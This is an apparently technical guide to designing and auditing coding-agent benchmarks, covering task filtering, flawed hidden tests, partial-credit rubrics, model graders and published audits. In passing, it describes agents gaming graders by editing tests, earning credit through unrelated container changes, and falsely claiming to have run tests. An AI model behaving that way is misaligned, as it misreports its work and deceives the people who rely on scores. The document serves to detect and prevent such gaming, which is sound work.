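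The resulting tasks were hard and varied widely in difficulty. Average scores per task across the seven models ranged from 2.5% to 69.5%, with a median of 46.2%. Scores include partial credit, so an average of 46% means that models typically completed part of the task. No task was fully solved by all seven models, and on 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

The hardest task is to add a new export format to CirC, a compiler. All seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on it, so they probably all earned the same small piece of credit and got no further. The task therefore can't rank the current models, though it can still detect a future breakthrough.

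Keeping the tasks that models fail leaves room for new models to improve, so the benchmark stays useful for longer. It also has two drawbacks.

Using models to filter out easy questions can penalize those same models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with a panel of four models and a rule that keeps a question if fewer than half of them answer it correctly. Suppose that exactly one of the other three gets a question right. If model A gets it wrong, the question stays and counts against A. If A gets it right, the question is removed and A loses the credit. Counting A's own answers in the filter can therefore lower its score on the final set but never raise it.

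Running the filtering models again may not remove the penalty against them. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, Li found that the penalty persisted when the same models received the questions in another format. When one family of models held half the votes, its other members were also slightly disadvantaged. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, such a bias from the trial runs would most likely count against Anthropic's models, although Claude Opus 5.5 still had the highest score. A builder can reduce the problem by filtering with models from several developers and leaving those models out of the published ranking, or at least marking them.

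The other cost is a higher share of broken tasks. Suppose that a builder has 1,000 candidates, 100 of them broken in a way that makes every attempt fail, and keeps only those that a model fails:

| | Model solves 80% of sound tasks | Model solves 95% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks it fails (of 900) | 180 | 45 |
| Broken tasks it fails (of 100) | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks the builder keeps | 280 | 145 |
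| Share of kept tasks that are broken | 36% | 69% |

A better model solves more of the sound tasks, so the filter removes more of them, while the number of faulty tasks stays the same. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) expresses this as θ = πc/f, where θ is the share of kept tasks that are faulty, π is the share of tasks in the original pool that are faulty, c is the share of faulty tasks that survive the filter, and f is the share of all tasks that survive. In the right-hand column, θ is 0.10 × 1 / 0.145, or 69%.

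Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose labels people have since rechecked. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% of those images were the kind such a filter is meant to find, which have a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier could name.

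Audits of coding benchmarks have also found many faults among the hardest tasks, including flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. The table above simplifies how filtering affects broken tasks. A filter that keeps only tasks that models fail tends to remove those with tests so lax that wrong solutions pass, so the remaining faults are mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

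People can remove many of the faulty examples by checking what the filter keeps. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier had got wrong, people selected only clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The equivalent for coding tasks is to have each task that no model solves examined by an engineer who didn't write it. Discarding those tasks automatically would take less work, but it would also remove the valid ones, which leave room for better models to score higher.

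### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so high, or so close together, that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Scores can bunch together well below 100%. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so the 0.9-point range is about one task. The same four models' scores spanned 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks use different tasks and harnesses, and only ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the wider spread comes from choosing harder tasks.

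Partial credit helps separate models at the bottom of the ranking. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full credit in only 1% to 4% of their runs, so pass-or-fail grading would have left them almost tied. With partial credit, they scored between 32% and 40%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

Deleting the tasks that every leading system solves makes each evaluation cheaper but doesn't help distinguish the leaders. Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified using only the 209 tasks that separated the top 20. The range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but a statistical test still couldn't separate any system from the one directly below it. The deleted tasks had never affected the differences between the leaders, so removing them only stretched the scale.

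New tasks help to rank strong systems if some of those systems solve them and others fail, and the better systems tend to be the ones that succeed. A builder who selects tasks on this basis should use one group of models to choose the tasks and then rank a different group. Otherwise, the selection will distort the ranking in the way Li describes.

### An even spread or only hard tasks

The right mix depends on what the score is for.

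| Use of the score | Suitable mix |
|---|---|
| Rank this year's strongest models | Mostly tasks that they solve between 20% and 80% of the time |
| Follow progress over several years | An even spread, from fixes that take minutes to projects that take days |
| Choose a model for a company | The same mix as the company's own work, including the simple requests |
| Notice when an update breaks a product | Tasks that the current version almost always solves |
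| Judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability | Carefully checked tasks just below, at and above that level |

A set of only hard tasks is the cheapest way to rank the strongest models, because few runs go to problems they all solve, but it's a poor guide for buyers. For example, a buyer can't infer from Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE what share of a company's ordinary requests it would complete, or whether a much cheaper model could handle most of them.

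Tasks can also be too hard to be useful yet. Snorkel AI lists a solve rate for each of the 50 public tasks in Senior SWE-Bench, and 32 of them are at 0%. To solve a task, an agent must pass several code quality checks as well as the tests. The leading model's overall score is 39.3% with the quality checks and 61.8% without them, so some of the zeros may reflect strict style standards. Until an agent solves one of these tasks, that task can't affect a ranking based on the stricter score.

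For a general-purpose benchmark, the safer choice is a range of difficulty with most tasks in the middle. Out of 100 tasks, a builder might include 20 that current models nearly always solve, 60 that they solve some of the time and 20 that they rarely or never solve. The easy tasks reveal basic failures and give weaker models a meaningful score. The hardest tasks become more useful as models improve, provided an engineer has confirmed that they are sound.

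The builder should publish results for each difficulty band along with the total. A five-point gain on easy tasks may mean that an agent has become more reliable, while the same gain on the hardest tasks may mean that it can do something new. To keep the bands comparable from year to year, the builder can define them by how long the tasks take a human, since bands based on solve rates change with every new model.

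## Writing a grader that accepts good solutions and rejects bad ones

Whether a hard task is sound depends mostly on its grader, which can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong or incomplete one. The first error lowers scores and the second raises them, so a benchmark with both can have a plausible average score while misjudging many individual attempts.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

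The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a Python program's classes. A user complained that it ignored *type hints*, the labels that record what kind of data a variable holds, and asked for something like `a : String` in the diagram. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. As OpenAI points out in its audit, the issue never mentions that function, and a correct fix doesn't need it. If an agent solves the problem without creating `get_annotation`, Python can't load the test file, and every test in it fails.

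The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the request, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed two other issues in the same pull request, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

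The pylint test is overly strict because it requires one way of doing the work, and the SymPy test is overly broad because it checks work that nobody requested. Of the 138 often-failed tasks in OpenAI's audit, 35.5% had overly strict tests and 18.8% had overly broad ones.

A hidden test can even contradict the request. In one SWE-Bench Pro task described in OpenAI's later audit, the request specifies the exact spacing for entries in a table of contents, but the hidden test expects different spacing, so an agent that follows the request fails.

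Tests can also contradict each other. Developers sometimes change an existing test along with the code, for example to require `float32` output instead of `float16` for the same inputs. An agent told to keep all existing tests passing can't satisfy both the old and new versions. To avoid this, *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, applies each reference solution, runs every existing test in the repository, and drops the task if any fail.

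*Relic* (2026) gives a useful rule for hidden tests: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." If the task is to write a program that reads JSON and CSV files, hidden tests can use any valid JSON or CSV file, but they should not require YAML support, because that would add a requirement missing from the task description.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

*Weak tests* pass solutions that don't fully work. An agent's solution can fail in places where the developers' fix was unlikely to fail, and the developers' tests may not run all the code the agent changed.

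*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified by adding some that run code the original tests never reached and others that reject plausible but wrong solutions generated for this purpose. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions from the top 30 agents that the original tests had accepted. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Some of the new tests may be too strict, so some of the rejected solutions may be correct.

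*SWE-Proof* (2026) audited solutions against formal requirements, which are statements precise enough for software to check mechanically. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the ordinary tests on 421 of 500 tasks, but 122 of those solutions broke a formal requirement. Counting these as failures lowers its score from 84.2% to 59.8%. The model worked from structured requirements, and the researchers did not run the same audit without them, so the rate may differ in other setups.

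Proving that tests are too weak is easier than proving that they are too strict, because an auditor needs only one solution that passes the tests and visibly does the wrong thing. Yao and colleagues instruct their auditing agent to look for "ghost branches", code in a passing solution that the tests never run, and to support every claim with something executable, such as a script that reproduces the fault. A failing solution is much weaker evidence that a test is too strict, because the solution may be wrong, so someone has to compare the test with the request.

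### Measuring the gap between request and tests

Part of that comparison can be automated. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built an audit that reads a benchmark's tests in five programming languages without running them. It classifies every name, file path and fixed value that a test depends on, and flags those that an agent could neither find in the request nor infer from it. On held-out examples, 89.2% of its flags were correct, and it caught 92.9% of the cases it should have flagged.

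Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, where some tasks depend on earlier ones. In 25 of its 98 graded tasks, at least one test needs a name or path that an agent can't infer. Across 35 published runs, the groups of code and tests that depend on such a detail failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar groups that don't. The groups that failed more often might also have been harder, so Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled, so a correct program can fail a whole group of tests over one name.

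The ranking of agents stayed the same when Ding removed the affected tests, but scores within individual repositories shifted. The affected tests favoured agents that reproduce the original project's names, which an agent can do by guessing well or by remembering the project. The benchmark is not supposed to measure either ability.

Ding looked at four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks have a gap when the request is a release note or a summary by a language model, but almost none do when people screened the tasks or wrote the request to fit the tests. A builder who has a model summarise a pull request should therefore expect to check every name in the tests.

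A search for missing names and values won't settle every dispute, because tests can also check behaviour that the request leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge this. Each model reads the request and the hidden tests, but not the repository or the reference solution. It then considers whether every reasonable, correct fix would pass the fail-to-pass tests, and scores the task from 1 to 4. Their prompt gives an invented example for each score:

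| Score | Would every reasonable fix pass? | Request | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes; the request states what the test checks | Clearing a queue leaves items behind | The queue is empty after clearing |
| 2 | Yes; a careful reader would infer the rest | 2.5 rounds to 2 and should round to 3 | −2.5 also rounds to −3 |
| 3 | No; the test requires one valid result among several | An unknown file format should give a clear error | The error has one exact wording |
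| 4 | No; the test checks how the developer wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes | A private function replaces the emoji with "?" |

The method flags a task only if both models score it 3 or 4. Aggarwal and Hu checked it on 206 tasks whose quality was already clear from human reviews or agents' results. The pair flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with overly strict tests and 4 of the 94 sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 17 of the sound tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the pair. Adding GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude Opus 5.5 therefore didn't improve the results, but a builder can't know in advance which model to trust. All 206 tasks were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

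The pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this gap, because the averages were still 41% and 93% among fixes that engineers expected to take under 15 minutes.

### Loosening the tests

Low solve rates still don't show that the failed solutions were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests and graded the solutions again.

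1. They collected 2,186 failed solutions to 108 of the flagged tasks. Each had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass test, so it hadn't broken anything that already worked.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to accept other reasonable fixes. It could loosen only what the request leaves open, it could decline, and it never saw the agents' solutions.
3. They kept the loosened tests only if the unrepaired code still failed, the reference solution passed, and solutions that had solved the original task still solved it.
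4. They ran the failed solutions against the new tests.

The model produced valid tests for 93 of the 108 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 failed solutions, 1,331 (61%) passed the new tests. In one Django task, for example, the goal was to restore the length limit on a username box. The original test requires the code to store the limit as the number 255. Many agents stored it as the text "255", which puts the same limit on the web page. When the test checked the page instead, 22 of the 23 failed solutions passed.

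Loosening a test will let some failed solutions pass, whether or not the original test was unfair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions then passed. Most of these solutions came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few of them and found that in four of the five tasks the agents had fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests were too weak.

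Loosening a test so that it accepts good solutions can also make it accept bad ones, as a pylint task shows. The issue calls for pylint to store its data in `~/.local/share`, following a standard, instead of in its own hidden folder. The original test requires the folder for cached files instead, and none of the 30 submissions solved the task. All 30 passed the loosened test, but that test accepts almost any full path that names pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use.

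If every newly passing solution counted, each submission would gain 33 to 60 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound because some of the solutions are probably wrong. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests had the opposite effect on a similar group of agents, reducing the number of tasks each had solved by about 73 on average. Rejecting correct solutions and accepting wrong ones are therefore both large sources of error in SWE-bench Verified, and an agent's score could be about right even if it gets credit for the wrong tasks.

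Aggarwal and Hu found that 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places, whereas Ding found that the ranking on SWE-Milestone held. These results are compatible because faulty tests distort a ranking most when the systems' scores are close. On the list that Aggarwal and Hu used, the first-place system solved only 43 more tasks than the thirtieth, so a system that gains a few more tasks than its neighbours can overtake several of them.

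### Completing the request instead

The other repair is to keep the test and add the missing requirement to the request. This makes sense when other people's code depends on the detail, as it does on a public function's name, while loosening the test is better for details that don't matter, such as the wording of a warning.

For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, three models from different developers checked each request against the starting code and the hidden tests. They judged whether the request described all the behaviour a competent engineer would need to pass the tests, without dictating how to implement it. Amazon required all three to accept the same text for each of the benchmark's 4,404 requests. However, the writers and reviewers had seen the tests, so they could have shaped a request around a test that checks the wrong thing.

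*E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for building whole programs from scratch, writes the hidden tests before the request and has two models review them separately. One model compares the tests with the reference program, without reading the request, to check that they cover the main features and accept different implementations. The other compares the tests with the request, without seeing the reference program, and flags any test that depends on an unstated choice. Coding agents then attempt the task, and reviewers examine the tests they failed. A test that several agents fail for the same reason may be enforcing an unstated assumption.

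### Partial credit, caps and gates

Pass-or-fail grading gives a nearly finished migration the same zero as an untouched repository. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, each task's author instead divides the work into criteria, typically ten, with weights that add up to 1. Most criteria are small programs that use the software as another developer would, for example by adding a job to a queue and removing it again. A solution can therefore earn full credit whatever its internal design.

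The danger is that an agent can collect many small credits while missing the point of the task. Vrdoljak and colleagues add two rules to prevent this. A *blocker* is a criterion that the solution must pass, and missing it caps the score. A *gate* is a condition that earns no points, but failing it reduces the score to zero. An author might use a gate to require that the agent leaves the repository's existing tests unchanged. For one run, with criterion scores cᵢ between 0 and 1, weights wᵢ and a cap κ, the score is:

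- 0 if any gate fails;
- min(Σwᵢcᵢ, κ) if all gates pass but a blocker fails;
- Σwᵢcᵢ if all gates and blockers pass.

Suppose the task is to add a data export, and the grader has a cap of 0.60 (an example figure from Vrdoljak and colleagues) and a gate that forbids changes to existing tests.

| Criterion | Weight | All conditions met | Audit record missing | Existing tests edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
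| The file contains the right rows | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A very large export finishes | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Impossible date ranges give clear errors | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The export leaves an audit record (blocker) | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **Final score** | | **0.90** | **0.60** | **0** |

Without the audit record, the agent loses 0.15 for the criterion and another 0.15 because of the cap. The cap doesn't lower the scores of weaker attempts, so a run with a weighted sum of 0.45 would keep that score even though the essential part was missing.

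In the actual evaluation, failed blockers lowered the scores of 274 of 3,495 runs (7.8%), and failed gates set the scores of 80 (2.3%) to zero. For three of the seven models, the runs that failed a gate had earned almost no credit anyway. The rules lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score the most, by 3.7 points, because strong runs have more credit to lose. The models would rank in the same order without these rules.

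Gates matter more within a single task. One task concerns cancelling jobs in Asynq, a library for running work in the background. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the lowest-ranked models, averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues give this as the clearest case of gates catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. A mistaken gate could distort scores just as much, so benchmark authors should reserve gates for conditions that no maintainer would trade for other improvements. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have a gate.

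An average of partial scores is also easy to misread. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% but earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs. The average is useful for comparing models, while the full-credit rate is closer to how often a team could accept the work as it stands. A benchmark with partial credit should publish both.

### A model that inspects and runs the work

Executable checks can't easily detect whether an agent questioned a false premise or falsely claimed to have run a test. For sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues use a second coding agent, GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, as the grader.

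When the agent finishes, software records its changes and the full transcript of its session. For 44 of the 60 tasks, the software also runs checks, usually the repository's own tests, and marks failures that existed before the agent began. The grader uses this output as evidence, never as the score. It also reads the transcript, runs the code and, in 17 tasks, can open the application in a browser. Notes from the task's author give it facts about the codebase and list the files to look at. For each criterion, the grader returns "pass", "partial" or "fail" and cites its evidence.

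Heiner and colleagues illustrate a criterion with an invented request. A company's partners keep resending messages that its server failed to process, and the user wants the server to acknowledge them anyway so that the partners stop. An agent that does only this could lose the messages for good. The criterion accepts any design that saves them or a clear warning to the user. It would be hard to write a hidden test that covers all the possible designs, and a hidden test couldn't assess the warning.

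The pass rule counts a "partial" as a miss on any gating criterion, meaning one in the top two of four severity levels. The grader isn't given the severities. The software applies them after grading, so the benchmark's builders can try a different pass rule without regrading.

Heiner and colleagues compared three models with software engineers to see whether models can do this job. On five tasks, a second engineer also labelled the attempts without seeing the first engineer's labels.

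| Agreement with the first engineer | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on criteria (293) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Choice of the better attempt (15 pairs) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

On single criteria, the models agreed with the engineer as often as a second engineer did. But both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own whenever all three models agreed, which probably raised every figure in the first row. The table doesn't include the production grader, GPT-6 Sol, which Heiner and colleagues chose after judging it on par with more expensive models in an internal comparison.

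Agreement of 85% leaves considerable room for error when an attempt must meet every gating criterion to pass. The tasks have about six such criteria on average. If a grader wrongly failed 15% of the criteria that an attempt had met, and its mistakes were independent, an attempt that met all six would pass only 38% of the time (0.85⁶). The real figure is probably higher, because some disagreements are the engineer's mistakes, and in others the grader accepts a criterion that the engineer rejected. But the leaderboard grades each attempt once, so readers can't see how often a second grading would change the result.

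### FrontierCode and the maintainer's decision

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Heiner and colleagues explain that the projects' maintainers wrote the criteria, which cover correctness, tests, scope, style and code quality. A change that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. The data export without an audit record would earn 0.60 under the ExpertCrowd-SWE rules, but zero in FrontierCode if the maintainer had made the record a blocking criterion.

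The zero is closer to a real review, where a maintainer doesn't merge 60% of a change, but the cap keeps more information about how far the agent got. ExpertCrowd-SWE also asks its authors to think like a maintainer deciding whether to merge, so the two approaches differ mainly in how they score a solution that narrowly fails.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and existing code. This makes grading more like a demanding code review, but also brings back the problem of tests that go beyond the request. A longtime maintainer may consider a requirement obvious when a capable newcomer would not.

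Both versions judge only the change to the code. sudo L7 also judges the agent's conduct and final report, so an agent can fail even if any maintainer would merge its change. That is reasonable if the agent will work with people who rely on its reports. If a team always reviews the code, a verdict on the change alone may be more useful.

### Choosing between tests, rubrics and model graders

| Grader | Cost | Repeatability | What it can see |
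|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Low per attempt; good tests take time to write | High, if none are flaky | Behaviour that the author thought to check |
| Weighted rubric of executable checks | Low per attempt; more work for the author | High | The same, plus how much of the task works |
| Model grader with a rubric | A model session for every attempt, plus the author's work | Lower; verdicts can vary and the model can change | Design, judgement and honest reporting as well as behaviour |
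| Review by engineers | Highest | Limited; engineers also disagree | Almost anything, given enough time |

Tests remain the cheapest way to compare many models, but a change that passes them may still need work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that a maintainer couldn't easily use as it was, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or had other quality problems. Those agents are now old, but the finding still shows that tests of behaviour can miss such problems.

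Model graders are affordable for occasional checks. Aggarwal and Hu spent $94 on all 2,686 calls to their two judges. Grading with an agent that runs the code takes more work per attempt, and the sudo L7 leaderboard needed about 3,400 grading sessions to cover 19 models with three attempts at each of 60 tasks. Model graders may favour work by models from their own family. That bias can't explain the top of the sudo L7 ranking, because the grader was an OpenAI model and the top three models were Anthropic's.

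For most benchmarks, a combination of executable checks and a model grader works best. The checks should decide whatever a program can observe, such as the contents of an exported file. The model grader can then judge the few important things that no program can check, with a written criterion and evidence for each verdict. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, model-judged criteria make up only 0.85% of the total weight, so a biased judge could hardly affect the result. sudo L7 can't limit its grader in this way because it measures judgement and reporting. It needs a larger comparison between model verdicts and those that engineers reach independently, and that comparison should include the model that does the actual grading.

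Benchmark builders should keep every attempt along with its score. When the developer of a grading model withdraws it, builders can regrade the old attempts with the replacement and compare the two sets of scores to see how much the change of grader affects them.

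## Checking tasks before release and auditing them afterwards

A grader is software, so its builder can test it on solutions whose correct score is already known. These tests take little effort and catch many broken tasks before release. Other faults appear only when strong agents attempt the tasks or when outside software changes, so someone has to keep auditing the benchmark for as long as people use its scores.

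### Solutions with a known score

For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues made the most basic checks part of building each task's container. The build grades three versions of the repository and fails unless all three get the right score.

| Version of the repository | Required score | What a different score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| With the reference solution | 1.00, with every criterion passing | A broken environment, or a grader that rejects its author's own solution |
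| Untouched | 0, with every criterion failing | Credit for doing nothing |
| With only a comment added | 0, with every criterion failing | Credit for making any change at all |

Under the rule about individual criteria, a check that old features still work can't earn points by itself, because it would pass on the untouched repository. The author has to make it a gate or combine it with a check of the new behaviour.

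All three tests involve only the solution that the author had in mind. The pylint task that requires a function named `get_annotation` would pass them, because the developers' own fix contains that function. *Control patches* are additional solutions that a builder writes to see whether the grader classifies them correctly. ExpertCrowd-SWE has three kinds:

- **Valid alternatives (35 tasks)** solve the problem by another route and must pass. A failure means that the grader is too strict.
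- **Lazy attempts (42 tasks)** do little or nothing and must score low. A high score means that partial credit is too generous.
- **Cheating attempts (30 tasks)** try to pass without doing the work, for example by changing the tests, and must fail.

Fewer than half of the 100 tasks have any control patches, and 65 have no valid alternative solution. For those 65, only trial runs and review provide evidence that the grader accepts a correct solution different from the reference. An alternative solution is weaker evidence if the same person wrote it and the grader, since both may rest on the same assumptions. It would be better to have it written by an engineer who has read only the request.

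### Trial runs and review

Trial runs with a strong agent produce solutions that the task's author didn't think of. The average score shows roughly how hard the task is, but a builder learns more about the grader by reading individual attempts. Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro in two ways. In the first audit, a language model compared each request with the tests and the reference solution, without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed its findings, which flagged 161 tasks. In the second, a model read the failed runs of four agent setups and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed. About a fifth of the 200 flagged tasks were therefore found only because the tests had rejected an agent's reasonable solution.

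Successful runs need checking too, because a lax test can pass faulty code. Yao and colleagues built an auditing agent that examines passing attempts and writes new tests to expose any faults. A second agent compares those tests with the request and decides which to keep, because the auditor could otherwise mark an attempt wrong for missing something nobody had asked for.

At Toptal, people review each task twice. The task's author first submits a draft with the repository, request and grading plan, and starts building only after a reviewer approves it. Once the trial runs are done, a senior engineer examines them along with the request, environment, reference solution and grader, and sends back any task that falls short. The recorded reasons for rejection include four untested reference solutions, three weak, broken or opinion-only graders, and one impossible task. Software can catch an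 untested reference solution by running it, but a person usually has to judge whether a grader measures the right thing.

### Testing the grader's own behaviour

A grader can score every known solution correctly and still fail in use, for example because grading one attempt changes the result of the next. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, developed eight checks for such faults. Chen calls them *oracle-integrity* checks because *oracle* is the software testing term for the part of a test that decides between pass and fail.

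Chen tested these checks on tau-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Its grader compares the final state of a database with the state that a reference series of actions would produce. The right-hand column below gives a possible equivalent of each check for a coding benchmark.

| Requirement | How to test it on a coding benchmark |
|---|---|
| Grading leaves the work unchanged | Compare the agent's files before and after grading |
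| Repeated grading gives the same verdict and leaves the same state | Grade one attempt twice |
| Order makes no difference | Grade a batch forwards and then backwards |
| If the grader crashes, it reports the error and restores the state | Interrupt it and look for an error message instead of a score |
| The agent's final work survives the end of the session | Compare the agent's last version with the version that reaches the grader |
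| Doing nothing fails, even with a claim of success | Submit no changes and a confident report |
| The reference solution passes | Grade the reference solution |
| An acceptable variation passes | Change the format of an output where the request allows it |

To test the checks, Chen planted faults in the graders for tau-bench's two settings and for a small artificial one. The checks caught 54 of the 57 cases in which a planted fault measurably changed the grader's behaviour. All three misses involved the same fault, a grader that hid its own errors. A simpler set of checks caught 20 fewer cases and took a little over half as long. Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so the success rate on unknown faults could be much lower. None of the checks detected it when the grader accepted a wrong number because it contained the digits of the right one.

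The study also measured the effect of a real grading fault. Tau-bench's grader worked out the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying the reference actions, but it didn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The first score was unaffected, but Chen's harness scored each session again after it had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader was comparing the reference with itself. Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. The four agents lost between 24 and 34 points each, and the top agent, which had led by only 0.3 points, fell to third.

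A coding benchmark runs a similar risk if grading leaves files in a container that someone later grades again. Chen couldn't apply the checks to a second agent framework because outside software couldn't reconstruct the reference solution's final state. A builder who wants to use them should make sure that other programs can create a fresh environment, read its state and call the grader.

### Separating the grader from the agent's workspace

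An agent can change many things in its container besides the project's code, including settings, installed packages and temporary files. If the grader runs in the same container, the grade depends on all of these, so an agent could earn credit for a change that has nothing to do with solving the task.

Running the agent and the grader in the same container can also penalise honest work. When Dan and colleagues compared harnesses, they graded 5,778 attempts in the containers that the agents had used. In 13 attempts, the agent had rebuilt a component using one copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, and the grader used another. The grader crashed, and the attempts counted as failures.

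The usual remedy is to copy the agent's changes into a fresh container and run the hidden tests there. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, keeps its hidden data in a separate grader that has no network access and collects only the files the task asked for. ExpertCrowd-SWE grades in the agent's container but puts the reference solution and grader in a folder that the agent's user account can't open. This is simpler but offers less protection, because it doesn't reset the rest of the environment.

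Even with isolation, benchmark designers still need to check what agents did. *OWE-Bench* reviewed all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard and set eight scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points and no rank changed, so the review mostly confirmed the scores.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in July. Both audits found many broken tasks, but OpenAI used a different method each time to choose which tasks to review, so the headline percentages measure different things.

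| | SWE-bench Verified, February | SWE-Bench Pro, July |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | Its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, with a further team checking any fault they reported | Agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
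| Tasks judged flawed | About 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 200 by the agent-assisted review, 249 by the engineers |
| Flawed tasks as a share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, not to all 500 in SWE-benchVerified. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, and broken tasks are more common among those. o3's solutions regularly passed the tests for the other 362 tasks, so those tests are less likely to reject correct work.

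If the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. Most tasks with lax tests would have been left out of the sample because they are easy to pass. Some tasks with overly strict tests would also have been left out, because a model can pass them by guessing or remembering the required detail.

In the July audit, the filter examined the instructions, tests and previous attempts for every task in SWE-Bench Pro's public set and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents explored the repository and ran its tests, partly to check whether an engineer could learn a missing detail from nearby code. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. In the other, engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis.

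The engineers judged more tasks broken than the agent-assisted review did, especially for lax tests. Lax tests were the problem they named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review. OpenAI plausibly concludes that the agents were conservative, but the engineers may also have expected to find faults, since every task they saw had already been flagged. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a sound task broken and helped to estimate how many faults the filter missed among the other 445 tasks.

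An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the two are roughly compatible because the audit's figure covers only ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 tasks, 66% of the set, but this is not a comparable count of broken tasks. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific changes were to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's full test suite.

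### Faults that appear after release

A benchmark can need repair even after careful checking before release. The 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, an audit with language models and attempts to cheat their graders. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues then audited the benchmark and found 28 tasks that needed repair (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026).

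Sixteen of the 28 tasks had a mismatch between the request and the tests. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the tests rejected any change to the database file, though the request hadn't prohibited changing it. Eight had a problem with the environment, such as too little memory, time or disk space. Twelve suffered from *drift*, meaning something outside the task, such as a package or website, had changed since release. Some tasks had more than one fault.
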